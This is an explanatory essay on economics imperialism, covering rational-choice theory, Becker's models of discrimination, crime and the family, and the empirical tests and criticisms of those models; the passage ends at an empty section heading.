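# Economics imperialism: how rational-choice methods entered other disciplines, and the response

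## What economists exported to other disciplines

Economics imperialism is the use of economists' methods to explain matters that other disciplines study, such as crime, marriage, racial discrimination, voting and the rules of law. Many writers shorten the name to "economic imperialism", which historians also use for the economic side of empire. The movement took shape in the United States in the 1950s, much of it at the University of Chicago. Its members applied rational choice theory, which explains behaviour as the choice of the best available option, given consistent preferences and beliefs. Economists had built the theory to account for purchases, wages and output, but members of the movement held that nothing in it was specific to markets.

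The phrase "economic imperialism" is older than the movement it now describes. Ralph Souter, a New Zealander who taught economics at Columbia, used it in a footnote in 1933, and Endres and Donoghue (2010), in *Defending Marshall's 'Masterpiece'*, credit him with its first use in economics. He meant nearly the reverse of its later sense. He wanted economists to enter neighbouring fields "not to enslave them" but to help them grow, and he thought economics could advance only as fast as sociology and psychology did. He was criticising the London economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 had defined economics as the study of human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Under that definition, economics covers any choice made under scarcity, whether or not money changes hands, and takes people's ends as given. Souter objected that people's ends grow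 out of their experience and change with it, so economists cannot explain actual choices without asking about those ends. Milton Friedman, whom he taught, remembered Souter's book as almost unreadable, which may be one reason the friendlier sense of the phrase did not last.

Kenneth Boulding wrote of "economics imperialism" in 1969, and Gordon Tullock titled a chapter "Economic Imperialism" in 1972. The best-known text came from Chicago. In his lecture *Economics: The Imperial Science?*, Stigler (1984) cheerfully answered yes, saying that economists had moved aggressively into the central problems of neighbouring disciplines "without any invitations". He counted four fields in which they had produced a literature and a body of specialists: law, economic history, politics, and the study of social behaviour, which he credited Gary Becker with creating. He justified this reach with the definition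 of economics that Souter had attacked, reasoning that if virtually every conscious act involves ends and scarce means, then virtually all of them are open to economic analysis.

Earlier economists had noticed that their reasoning applied outside markets but had not developed the idea. Philip Wicksteed pointed out that Caesar, surprised by the Nervii, cut short his speech to the troops because moving promptly had become worth more than encouraging them further. But Stigler remarks that nobody went on to write a manual of efficient conduct for future Caesars. After 1950, economists did this work on a new scale, and they now wanted to change how scholars in other fields did theirs.

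### Maximizing, equilibrium and efficiency

Lazear (1999), a Stanford economist, gave the clearest inventory of what economics exported. *Economic Imperialism*, published in a journal in 2000, defined the subject as the extension of economics beyond its classical topics of consumer choice, the firm, explicit markets and the macroeconomy. Lazear traced its results to three habits of economists, who assume that people maximize something, require a model to have an equilibrium, and ask whether that equilibrium is efficient. An ordinary drive to work illustrates all three.

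Suppose 100 people drive into the same town each morning by one of two roads. The long road takes 40 minutes however many cars use it. The short road takes 10 minutes plus half a minute for every car on it. One driver, Anna, expects 40 cars on the short road, including her own, so she expects a 30-minute drive and takes that road. Economists represent her ranking as utility, a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. The short and long roads could be assigned minus 30 and minus 40, or 2 and 1, since only the order matters here. Maximizing utility means choosing the available option with the highest number.

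Thin rationality requires only that Anna's preferences, whatever they are, be consistent (if she ranks the short road above the long one and the long one above the train, she ranks the short road above the train) and that she pursue them efficiently. Thick rationality adds a claim about what people and organizations want, such as that commuters want to save time, firms want money and politicians want votes. If Anna takes the long road one morning, a thin theorist can conclude that she likes the view and values it more than the ten minutes she loses. A thick theorist who assumed that she wants to save time has made a wrong prediction. Thin versions are easier to apply in different fields, and they are also much harder to refute.

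Stigler addressed this objection himself, granting that one could easily reduce the theory to the tautology that whatever a person does is what he wished to do. He replied that economists also assume that people are right, on average, about the consequences of their actions, and that this assumption can turn out to be false. This only partly answers the objection, because someone who foresees consequences perfectly may still want anything at all. A definite prediction also requires an assumption about what people want.

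Lazear defends the assumption of maximizing by arguing that it yields predictions about situations nobody has yet observed. To make such predictions, however, the analyst usually has to go from one driver's choice to the choices of all hundred. If the others reason as Anna does, cars will keep shifting to the short road until it holds 60 and takes 40 minutes, the same as the long road. This is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. A sixty-first car would push the short road to 40.5 minutes, and a driver who left it would save nothing. The concept gives results that are hard to guess from the individual drivers. If the county cuts the long road's travel time to 35 minutes, ten cars leave the short road and it too takes 35 minutes, so drivers who never use the improved road gain as much as those who do.

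In Lazear's view, the insistence on equilibrium is what sets economists apart from other social scientists, some of whom deliberately leave it out because they think circumstances change before any society reaches it. That doubt has more force for rare choices, such as choosing a spouse or a constitution, than for commuting, where people choose again every morning and can learn from a bad choice.

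Efficiency is the third habit. In the original equilibrium the 100 drivers spend a total of 4,000 minutes on the road. If 30 of the 60 cars on the short road moved to the long one, the short road would take 25 minutes. The 30 drivers still on it would save 15 minutes each, everybody else would drive 40 minutes as before, and the total would fall by 450 minutes. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without someone losing, so the original equilibrium is inefficient even though every driver is choosing as well as she can. Lazear values such a finding because it raises the questions of which trade would have helped people, why it did not take place, and what institution might supply it. Here nobody owns the short road and a hundred drivers cannot easily bargain, so an economist will probably suggest a toll. If every driver values a minute at 20 cents, a toll of $3 leaves 30 cars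 on the short road. Those who pay it save time worth exactly $3, so no driver is worse off than before, and the town has $90 a morning to spend.

Most real policies hurt somebody. Suppose 40 households live beside the long road, and the extra traffic costs each of them $1 a morning in noise. The toll is no longer a Pareto improvement, because these households lose $40 between them. But it passes a weaker test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The town could pay the households $40 out of its $90, but an economist who uses "efficient" in the Kaldor-Hicks sense will call the toll efficient even if the town keeps the money.

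Lazear wrote as an advocate of economics' expansion into other disciplines, and he claimed that it had succeeded. He conceded, however, that rigour requires simplifying assumptions, which narrow what economists see. Sociologists and anthropologists may therefore be better at finding the issues, he thought, though worse at resolving them.

### Tastes held fixed

To predict what Anna does, an economist still needs some way to constrain claims about what she wants. The title of Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) means that there is no disputing about tastes. Economists had usually taken this to mean that once they had traced a difference in behaviour to a difference in tastes, they could leave the problem to psychologists. Stigler and Becker proposed a stricter rule, which was to treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the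 same for everyone. If tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, economists must keep looking for an explanation in prices and incomes. Under this rule, they can't explain a change in Anna's behaviour by saying that she has come to like the view, and must check whether the toll, the price of fuel or the value of her time has changed.

The rule would be hopeless if prices meant only the sums on price tags. Stigler and Becker therefore drew on a newer theory of the household, in which people get utility from things they produce for themselves with the help of what they buy. In symbols, slightly simplified, a household maximizes

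U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ).

Each Z is a "commodity" such as the enjoyment of music. X stands for the market goods that go into it, t for time, S for skill and training, and Y for any other inputs. Because Z isn't sold in a market, its price is a shadow price, the cost of the goods and time needed to produce one more unit.

Lazear illustrates the gain with leisure, here with invented figures. An evening at the opera takes two hours and a $60 ticket, while an afternoon of basketball takes four hours and is free. For someone whose time is worth $50 an hour, the opera costs $160 in all and basketball $200. For someone whose time is worth $10 an hour, the opera costs $80 and basketball $40. The first person would tend to choose the opera and the second basketball, even if their tastes were identical. Their tastes may still differ, but a difference in behaviour is poor evidence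 of that until somebody has worked out the prices.

Stigler and Becker argue that even habits that grow with practice do not require a change in taste. The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill, which they treat as a stock of capital, so a practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour. If he needs one hour for what once took him two, and an hour is worth $20, the shadow price of that much appreciation has dropped from $40 to $20, so he consumes more of it.

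For heroin, they reverse one sign in the model, so that past use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria. This raises the price of euphoria, so he ends up with less of it. He may still take more heroin if his demand for euphoria responds little to its price. A testable implication is that a tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' consumption only slightly, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one should reduce it substantially.

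Souter had complained that economists excluded the way experience forms people's wants. This model includes experience but treats it as a form of capital. Stigler and Becker thought this was useful because appeals to taste have "endless degrees of freedom", whereas an explanation based on prices must be consistent with demand falling when a price rises. Their argument is good where the analyst can measure the price, as with wages and opera tickets. It is weaker for music, since a stock of "music capital" is no easier to observe than a liking for music, and an analyst who can assume whatever stock fits the facts has most of the freedom that an appeal to taste would allow.

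Stigler and Becker said that the rule must be judged by its results, and did not claim to have proved it. They volunteered facts that it could not yet explain, including inflation. In their conclusion, they make the bolder claim that assuming differences in tastes has never illuminated any significant behaviour. Their four worked cases (addiction, habit, advertising and fashion) are thin support for such a broad claim.

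Whether or not it is true, the rule made economists' methods easier to use in other fields because it let newcomers leave so much out. An anthropologist explaining a marriage custom has to learn what people value and how they came to value it. An economist who holds tastes fixed can begin by asking what people give up by following the custom and what they would give up under the alternatives. Stigler gave a similar reason, "with limited confidence", for the timing of the movement. By 1907 Vilfredo Pareto had reduced the economic problem to goals and the obstacles to them, which exist everywhere. By 1940 good universities were training economists who could use the theory as a general method for analysing maximizing behaviour. Stigler admitted that this abstraction had also taken the theory further from the facts of the economy. He named subjects on which it had so far shed little light, such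 as nationalism, religious piety and the English revulsion against slavery. A large part of explaining each of these is explaining what people want.

### The first exports

The rule of 1977 came after two decades of practice that had not always conformed to it. Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treated prejudice as a taste that people pay to indulge, and let that taste differ between employers. In the same year, Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* modelled political parties as competitors for votes. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer published a study of American slavery in 1958. Stigler reports that it used capital theory to put the return on slaves at about 6 per cent, an ordinary rate, contrary to the received view that slavery was unprofitable. Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) argued that where bargaining costs nothing, the parties will put resources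 to the same use whichever of them holds the legal right. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why members of a large group often fail to contribute to something they all want. Richard Posner's *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973) applied the method to the main branches of legal doctrine.

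## Becker's models of discrimination and crime

When Becker wrote the doctoral thesis that became *The Economics of Discrimination*, the standard work on race in the United States was Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944). Myrdal was an economist, but his book contained almost no economic theory. He described a vicious circle in which discrimination kept black Americans poor, their poverty fed white prejudice, and the prejudice led to more discrimination. Later sociologists measured discrimination as a residual, the inequality that remained after accounting for differences in qualifications. According to *Redefining the Social in a Changing Society* (Fleury, 2009), several of them complained that their field had plenty of studies but no theory to connect them. Becker supplied a theory, but it did not include Myrdal's vicious circle.

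### The price of prejudice

Becker gave each employer a discrimination coefficient, d, which measures distaste for employing black workers. An employer who can hire a black worker at a wage w acts as if the worker cost w(1 + d). If d is 0.2 and the wage is $10 an hour, he acts as if the cost were $12. The extra $2 is the money value of his aversion, and nobody receives it. He will hire equally productive white workers at $11, giving up a dollar an hour on each, but if they ask for $13, he will hire black workers despite his prejudice. Economists call discrimination of this kind taste-based. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) explained that he had to widen economists' usual assumption that employers care only about productivity. He gave similar coefficients to employees, who may refuse to work under a black manager, and to customers.

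What black workers earn depends on the whole market. Suppose there are 1,000 equally productive workers, 200 of them black, and 100 firms with ten jobs each. The owners of 15 firms have no prejudice, 25 have a d of 0.2, and 60 have a d of 0.5, so the average is 0.35. Black workers go first to the unprejudiced firms, which have room for 150. The other 50 must work for owners whose d is 0.2, who will hire them only if white workers cost at least a fifth more. So if black workers earn $10, white workers earn $12. The gap depends on the marginal employer, the most prejudiced one black workers have to work for. If it depended on average prejudice, white workers would earn $13.50.

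If the 60 most hostile owners became twice as hostile, wages would stay the same, because those owners employ no black workers. If there were only 100 black workers, all of them could work for unprejudiced owners and the wage gap would disappear, even though 85 of the 100 owners were prejudiced. If there were 450, some would have to work for the most hostile owners, and white workers would earn 50% more than black workers.

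Becker's model also implies that competition erodes the wage gap. At the original wages, an unprejudiced owner pays ten black workers a total of $100 an hour, while an owner with a white workforce pays $120 for the same output. The unprejudiced firms can use their higher profits to expand. Once they have jobs for all 200 black workers, they bid against each other for these workers until black and white wages are equal. Prejudiced owners can then keep their white workforces at no cost, so the model predicts segregated firms with equal pay in the long run.

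Kenneth Arrow objected in 1972 that Becker's model of discrimination "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain". Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination*, reviewed economists' replies. If searching for a job takes time and money, for example, black workers cannot easily find the unprejudiced firms, and if expansion is costly, those firms may not grow. Charles and Guryan added that a prejudiced owner who closes his firm has to work somewhere, possibly beside black colleagues, and may accept lower profits to avoid that. The standard argument had assumed that his prejudice would end when he closed the firm.

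Becker came to think that employees and customers were far more important sources of discrimination than employers. Competition does little to counter their prejudice, because a shop owner whose customers avoid black sales staff loses money by hiring them.

### Testing the marginal employer

Economists published hundreds of studies of racial wage gaps after 1957, but Charles and Guryan knew of none that had tested the predictions of Becker's model about prejudice and wages. They measured prejudice using white adults' answers to the General Social Survey, a national survey of American attitudes, between 1972 and 2004. The questions included whether respondents would vote for a black candidate for president or support a law against interracial marriage. They excluded questions about government aid to black people, because someone with no racial hostility might oppose aid on other grounds.

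They could not observe the marginal employer directly, so they used an approximation. In a state where 10 per cent of the workforce is black, they took the white respondent at the tenth percentile of prejudice, counting from the least prejudiced. They then compared prejudice in 45 states with the wage gap between black and white men in full-time work, after adjusting for education and experience.

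The wage gap was strongly related to marginal prejudice but had no clear relation to average prejudice on its own. Where marginal prejudice was one standard deviation higher, relative black wages were about 3 per cent lower, a difference equal to nearly a quarter of the average adjusted gap. Black workers also earned relatively less in states where they made up a larger share of the population, as the model predicts. The attitudes of whites at the ninetieth percentile of prejudice had no detectable effect on wages, but states where those attitudes were worse spent less on welfare per black resident. Charles and Guryan attribute this difference to workers being able to avoid a hostile employer but not the result of a vote.

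The published version, *Prejudice and Wages* (Charles and Guryan, 2008), attributed about a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice. I would trust the pattern more than that figure. Forty-five states are a small sample, much of the variation is between the South and everywhere else, and the survey covered white adults in general rather than employers. In the working paper, prejudice at the tenth percentile had a statistically clear effect only after allowing for the black share of the population. The main results did survive controls for test scores and, within the South, for the relative quality of black and white schools, but Charles and Guryan still advised care in reading them as causal. Even so, few people without the model would have guessed that only the milder end of the distribution of prejudice affects black wages, rather than prejudice in general.

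Becker did not explain where prejudice comes from. In the same data, white prejudice tended to be worst in the regions with the largest black populations, and Charles and Guryan suggest that contact and competition for resources may be part of the cause. If so, d is partly caused by the conditions that the model uses it to explain, which is closer to Myrdal's account than to Becker's.

### Discrimination without distaste

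In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Arrow offered a rival explanation, now called statistical discrimination, in which employers use group membership as a clue because they cannot observe how productive an applicant will be. They have no distaste for any group. Suppose an employer believes that white applicants average 60 on a productivity scale and black applicants average 50. Her test is unreliable, so she gives equal weight to the score and the group average. If a white applicant and a black applicant both score 70, she predicts 65 for the white applicant and 60 for the black one.

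Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. If employers discount black applicants' qualifications, those qualifications pay less, and some black students will reasonably invest less in acquiring them. The group average then falls towards what employers expected. Arrow's objection to Becker largely fails here, because an employer whose belief is accurate gives up no profit by acting on it, and competitors have no cheaper labour to exploit.

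Researchers often test for discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest employers in the United States, enough to examine individual companies. A distinctively black name reduced the chance that the employer made contact by 2.1 percentage points, and the gap varied greatly between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method expected to be wrong about roughly one in twenty of the companies it identifies.

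Becker had assumed that employers differ in this way, and the concentration means that black applicants could avoid much of the discrimination if they knew which firms were responsible. The experiment also found discrimination at some of the country's biggest and most established firms, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that competition will soon remove it. But the experiment can't show whether recruiters acted on distaste or on beliefs about productivity, since either would produce the same lack of replies. It also didn't measure wages, so it doesn't test the prediction about the marginal employer.

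### Crime as a gamble

Becker said his interest in crime began one day in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University. He weighed the price of a parking lot against the chance and size of a fine for parking illegally on the street, and chose the street. As he walked to the examination, he thought that the city had probably made a similar calculation about people like him. He gave the student this problem as the first question, before he had solved it himself.

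Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources in other ways. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, including any psychological satisfaction, p the probability of conviction, and f the punishment expressed in money. The expected utility is then

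EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Suppose an offence brings in $25,000. Under one policy the courts convict half of all offenders and fine each $4,000. Under another they convict one in ten and fine each $20,000. The expected fine is $2,000 in both cases, which leaves an offender with $23,000 on average. An offender who is risk neutral, meaning he cares only about average income, is therefore indifferent between the policies.

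The two policies do not cost the public the same. For every 1,000 offences, the first requires 500 convictions and the second only 100, although both collect $2 million in fines. Becker wrote society's total loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO,

where O is the number of offences, D the net harm they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term the social cost of punishment. He included theft in the harm even though it only moves property from one person to another, because thieves use up time and equipment that could have produced something. The coefficient b is about zero for a fine, since the state receives what the offender pays. For prison it is greater than one, because the prisoner loses his freedom and earnings and the public pays for the guards.

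If offenders are risk neutral, the government can lower the chance of conviction and raise the fine in proportion without changing the number of offences, and it saves money on police and courts. It should therefore continue until the chance of conviction is close to zero and the fine is enormous. But a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, and Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with first showing that under risk neutrality the best fine equals that wealth.

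Becker did not recommend this policy for all offenders, because the argument depends on their attitude to risk. A risk-averse offender dislikes a small chance of a $20,000 fine more than an even chance of a $4,000 one, which strengthens the case for high fines. Someone who enjoys risk prefers the small chance of the larger fine, so the unlikely $20,000 fine deters him less. Becker thought that most actual offenders enjoyed risk, at least at the levels of punishment then in force. For them, the best policy generally combines a moderate punishment with a real chance of conviction. He also noted that juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very severe, which raises the cost of each conviction, and that people may object to punishing a few offenders heavily while most go free.

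His preference for fines over prison was firmer. If catching offenders cost nothing, the ideal fine would equal the harm done by one more offence, just as a tax on a polluter should equal the harm of the smoke. Anyone whose gain from the offence exceeded the harm to others would then commit it and pay. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, points out that this implies an optimal amount of crime, usually above zero. This seems sensible enough for illegal parking, but it is much harder to accept for assault. In Becker's formula, the attacker's satisfaction is a benefit to set against the victim's injuries, and most people would not count it as one.

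### Certainty and severity

People with experience of the courts had long believed that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker knew of this belief and cited early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States that supported it. Later reviews mostly support it too. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, surveyed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. Tyler (2025) reviewed research on how people estimate their own risks and ranked the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Reforming Criminal Justice*, argues more narrowly that the chance of being caught deters more than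 whatever the courts do afterwards.

David Lee and Justin McCrary tested whether longer sentences deter crime by following young offenders in Florida past their eighteenth birthdays. In many American states, offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at a fixed age, so the sentences they face rise abruptly while little else about them changes from one week to the next. If longer sentences deterred them strongly, their offending should have dropped sharply at 18, but it hardly dropped.

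Becker could fit such results into his model by inferring that offenders enjoy risk. The model then implies that "crime does not pay", since people who enjoy risk will accept a lower average income from crime than from safer legal work. But he inferred this taste for risk from the behaviour he wanted to explain. If severity had mattered more, he could have inferred that offenders were risk averse. This part of the theory can be tested only if someone measures offenders' attitude to risk in another way.

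Lee and McCrary preferred another explanation, that offenders care little about the distant future. Suppose a man gives each year in prison 80 per cent of the weight of the year before. A five-year sentence is then equivalent to about 3.4 years at full weight, and a ten-year sentence to about 4.5. Doubling the sentence raises its deterrent effect by only about a third, whereas doubling his chance of conviction doubles the expected punishment. Impatience is compatible with rational choice, but its policy implications differ from those of a love of risk. It suggests that punishing people sooner would deter more crime, and that the last years of a long sentence deter hardly anyone.

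Prison also reduces crime by holding people who would otherwise be offending, so a fall in crime after sentences rise does not necessarily mean that the threat of a longer term deterred anyone. The study of eighteen-year-olds is valuable partly because it measures behaviour immediately after the threatened punishment changes.

### The death penalty

In 1992 Becker said that the greatest controversies in this research concerned whether capital punishment deters murder, and that they were far from resolved. They began with Isaac Ehrlich, who had assisted Becker with the 1968 essay. In 1975 Ehrlich applied the model to murder, using national American data from the 1930s to the 1960s. He related the murder rate to economic conditions and the risks of arrest, conviction and execution, and estimated that each additional execution had prevented several murders. The sociologist Thorsten Sellin had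 earlier compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty and found no deterrent effect.

Ehrlich's estimate quickly reached the US Supreme Court, which had struck down the existing death-penalty laws in 1972. Robert Bork, who represented the federal government before the Court as Solicitor General, cited it to defend the laws that states had passed since. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) the Court upheld Georgia's new law, but the lead opinion called the statistical evidence inconclusive and left the question of deterrence to legislatures. By then other researchers had found that the deterrent effect disappeared when they left out the last few years of Ehrlich's data. Executions almost stopped in the 1960s while murder rose, but so did many other crimes that had never carried the death penalty. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded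 in 1978 that the available studies offered no useful evidence either way.

Around 2000, a new group of economists studied the question using annual data for individual states, and several again reported that executions saved lives. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers re-analysed these studies in 2005 and found that modest changes, such as using different years or measuring the risk of execution differently, could remove the effect or even make executions appear to increase murder. States execute so few people that any effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the murder rate. Donohue and Wolfers also found that homicide rates in the United States and Canada had risen and fallen together, although Canada carried out its last execution in 1962.

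The National Research Council returned to the subject in 2012. Its committee concluded that the research gave no information about whether capital punishment decreases murder, increases it or has no effect, and recommended that nobody use these studies to decide policy. The studies generally ignored the sentence a murderer would get if he were not executed, such as life in prison, and they relied on guesses about how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. Both omissions matter because, in Becker's formula, deterrence depends on how much worse execution is than the alternative sentence, multiplied by the risk as the murderer sees it. The researchers had no good measure of either. The committee's conclusion therefore leaves open whether the model is right about murder, but it does mean that a precise-looking number was used in a constitutional case without adequate support.

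### How the two fields responded

Becker recalled that *The Economics of Discrimination* got favourable reviews but "had no visible impact on anything". His students and colleagues remembered outright hostility, and many economists thought he should have left the subject to sociologists. Fleury describes a more mixed reception. Social scientists who studied race had been asking for a theory and so had reason to welcome Becker's, but some were uneasy about what it implied for the boundaries of sociology and labour economics. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015), the book took decades to have its full influence.

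The essay on crime spread faster among economists. Becker thought this was because the same method could be applied to enforcing any law, from clean-air rules to income tax, and he noted that the United States Sentencing Commission had used it to draw up rules for federal judges. He had been undiplomatic towards criminologists, claiming in the essay that a useful theory of crime could "dispense with special theories of anomie, psychological inadequacies, or inheritance of special traits". Anomie, roughly the breakdown of shared norms, was one of the main ideas in the sociology of crime. He also dismissed differential association, the theory that people learn crime from those around them, as an ad hoc concept.

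Criminologists already knew about deterrence, which Cesare Beccaria had analysed in the eighteenth century and Jeremy Bentham after him. The sociologist Jack Gibbs published a statistical study of it in 1968, the year Becker published his model of crime. Many criminologists took up a looser idea than Becker's, that offenders make choices, often quickly and with poor information. In the 1980s Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke used this idea in Britain to study how burglars pick houses and what makes a particular crime easier or harder, which led to advice on locks, lighting and building design. Other researchers asked people how likely they thought they were to be arrested, and also studied the effect of informal penalties such as the disapproval of family and friends.

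In later joint work, the economist Durlauf and the criminologist Nagin started from Becker's model and tentatively concluded that governments might reduce crime by shifting money from long prison sentences to policing. They also recommended adding to the model the psychological and sociological influences on offenders that Becker had hoped to do without.

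## Becker's economics of the family

Becker published an economic analysis of fertility in 1960 and brought together two decades of work on marriage, children and divorce in *A Treatise on the Family* (1981). By the time he wrote it, American birth rates had fallen for twenty years, divorce had become common, and mothers of young children were taking paid jobs in record numbers. Becker tried to explain these changes with the same assumptions he had applied to employers and criminals.

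Most economists had neglected the family. Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, recalls that the subject was not part of the curriculum at MIT when he was a graduate student in the early 1960s. But home economists such as Hazel Kyrk and Margaret Reid had studied household work decades earlier, and Reid's book on household production came out in 1934. According to *Pioneering Feminist Economics* (2024), Becker referred to Reid, his colleague at Chicago, only after others had pressed him to.

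### The household as a small factory

Bergstrom (1995) writes in *A Survey of Theories of the Family* that to a labour economist, a family looks like "a little factory". Its members produce meals, health and well-raised children, much as the listener in Stigler and Becker's model produces his own enjoyment of music. Becker modelled the household as having a single utility function, so that it chooses as one person would. Economists call this the unitary model.

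The members of such a household should divide their work by comparative advantage, with each doing the tasks for which he or she gives up least. Suppose a husband can earn $20 an hour or cook one meal an hour, while his wife can earn $24 or cook two meals. She is better at both jobs. But a meal costs the household $20 in lost wages if he cooks it and only $12 if she does, so the household has more to share if she cooks and he goes out to work. Becker added that skills grow with practice, so a small initial difference, whether from biology or from employers who underpay women, can lead to a complete division of labour.

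Lundberg and Pollak (2007), in *The American Family and Family Economics*, point out that this conclusion holds only if there are just two activities, home and market, and an hour of the husband's time at home is a perfect substitute for an hour of the wife's, after adjusting for skill. If a child gets something different from each parent, the case for keeping one of them at home is weaker. Pollak and Michael Wachter raised another difficulty in 1975. If a man enjoys cooking, his hour in the kitchen produces enjoyment as well as a meal, so the shadow price of the meal depends on how much he likes making it. An economist who explains his behaviour by that price has unknowingly brought tastes back into the explanation.

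Becker also used prices to explain family size. If a couple spend $10,000 a year on each of their two children, a third child would cost them another $10,000, or $15,000 if they spent that much on each. Each extra child also makes it more expensive to improve the schooling of all of them. Becker called this the trade-off between the quantity and the "quality" of children, where quality meant roughly how much parents invest in each. As parents stopped needing children for farm work and support in old age, they had fewer and spent more on each one. Rising wages for women had a similar effect, because they increased the earnings a mother gave up to look after a child.

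Becker's approach fits the broad trend in American births, which fell from 118 to 68 a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 between 1960 and 1980. Lundberg and Pollak, longtime critics of Becker, credit his approach with explaining most of the large changes in family behaviour since 1960. They are more cautious about his claim that women's growing earning power was the major cause, since women who expect fewer children also have more reason to invest in a career. The approach does less well with births outside marriage, which made up 37 per cent of American births by 2005. Economists have proposed several models of these births, but in Lundberg and Pollak's view none adequately explains how fast the numbers rose.

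Becker treated marriage as a matching market. In equilibrium, no man and woman could both do better by leaving their spouses to marry each other. Suppose one man and one woman could each earn $30 an hour, and another man and woman could each earn $20. Every couple sends one partner out to work, and all four people are equally good at running a home. If the high earners marry each other, the two couples earn $30 and $20, or $50 in total. If each high earner marries a low earner, both couples earn $30, or $60 in total. The extra income lets low earners offer high earners more than the high earners could get by marrying each other, so the model predicts that people with high wages will marry people with low wages.

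People tend to marry partners who resemble them in education and other measurable traits. David Lam showed in 1988 that economists can get this result by assuming that couples gain mainly from sharing things such as a house, rather than from dividing up work. Richer people then do best with partners who also want an expensive house. Becker's matching model also assumed that a couple can make a binding agreement before the wedding about how to share what they will have. This assumption conflicts with another part of the *Treatise*, where the head of the household decides almost everything, because such an agreement would leave him nothing to decide after the wedding.

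Becker's analysis of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, shows how an economist can go wrong by not knowing an institution well. He reasoned that letting men take more wives raises the demand for wives, so women's incomes should be higher than under monogamy. Bergstrom accepts that the price of a bride probably rises, and notes that anthropological evidence seems to support this. But a higher price need not benefit the bride. Where her family has the right to the payment, it will probably spend the money on a wife for one of her brothers, and anthropologists' field studies strongly support this.

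### The rotten kid theorem

Becker still had to explain why several people with different interests would act as if they had one utility function. In 1974 he proposed that one member of the family, the head, cares about the others' welfare and gives them money. Under his "rotten kid theorem," even a completely selfish child will then do whatever maximizes the family's total income.

Suppose a father earns $100 and his son $20, and the father's gifts always leave the son with half of the family's income. The father gives his son $40, and each has $60 to spend. The son then sees a way to gain $10 that would cost his father $20. If he takes it, he will have $30 and his father $80 before any gift. The family's income will fall to $110, and the father will give him only $25, leaving each of them with $55. The son would lose $5, so he refrains. For the same reason, he would give up $10 to bring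 his father $20. Adjusting the gift is enough to produce this behavior, so the father does not have to threaten or bargain with his son.

The theorem requires that the father be giving money. If the son earned $80 and the father $40, the father would give him nothing, and the son could keep the whole $10. Becker acknowledged this limit from the start. Theodore Bergstrom found a more serious one in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), which showed that the theorem is generally false if children care about how they spend their time as well as about money.

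An invented example shows why. A daughter has ten spare hours in which she could earn $10 an hour, and her father has $100. Her satisfaction equals her spending money multiplied by her free hours, because money is more useful to someone with time to enjoy it. Her father again divides the family's income equally. If she works for two hours, the family has $120, she gets $60 and eight free hours, and her satisfaction is 480. If she does not work, she gets only $50 but keeps all ten hours, and her satisfaction is 500. She therefore chooses not to work, which leaves the family's income at its lowest possible level, $100.

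Both would be better off if she worked two hours and received $65. Her satisfaction would be 520, and her father would have $55 instead of $50. But he chooses his gift after she has chosen her hours, and by then he would rather divide the $120 equally. Unless he can bind himself in advance, she has no reason to believe a promise of $65.

Bergstrom also worked out when the theorem does hold. As Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, a dictionary entry, explains, the widest class of cases requires each child's utility to have the form

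uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where xᵢ is the money spent on child i and a stands for the actions of everyone in the family. The factor A must be the same for everyone who shares the money. What people do may then change how much satisfaction there is to divide, but it cannot make a dollar worth more to one person relative to another. The daughter's free time did exactly that, because it made money more valuable to her and not to her father. Other economists showed that the theorem also fails when children can choose between spending now and saving for later, and when families face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move.

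Becker conceded in the enlarged edition of the *Treatise* (1991) that these criticisms had merit. He restricted the theorem to a single period in which parents choose last and everything can be bought and sold, a condition that excludes leisure. Pollak doubts that we can learn much about real families from a theorem with so many restrictions.

Becker and Nigel Tomes developed a related model in which caring parents pay for more education for the children who will benefit most from it, then use gifts and bequests to compensate the others. The model implies that parents should leave more to the children who earn less, yet about 80 per cent of the Americans in one survey intended to divide their estates equally. Parents do give more to needier children during their lifetimes, but these gifts are much too small to equalize their children's wealth.

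### Paying the mother instead of the father

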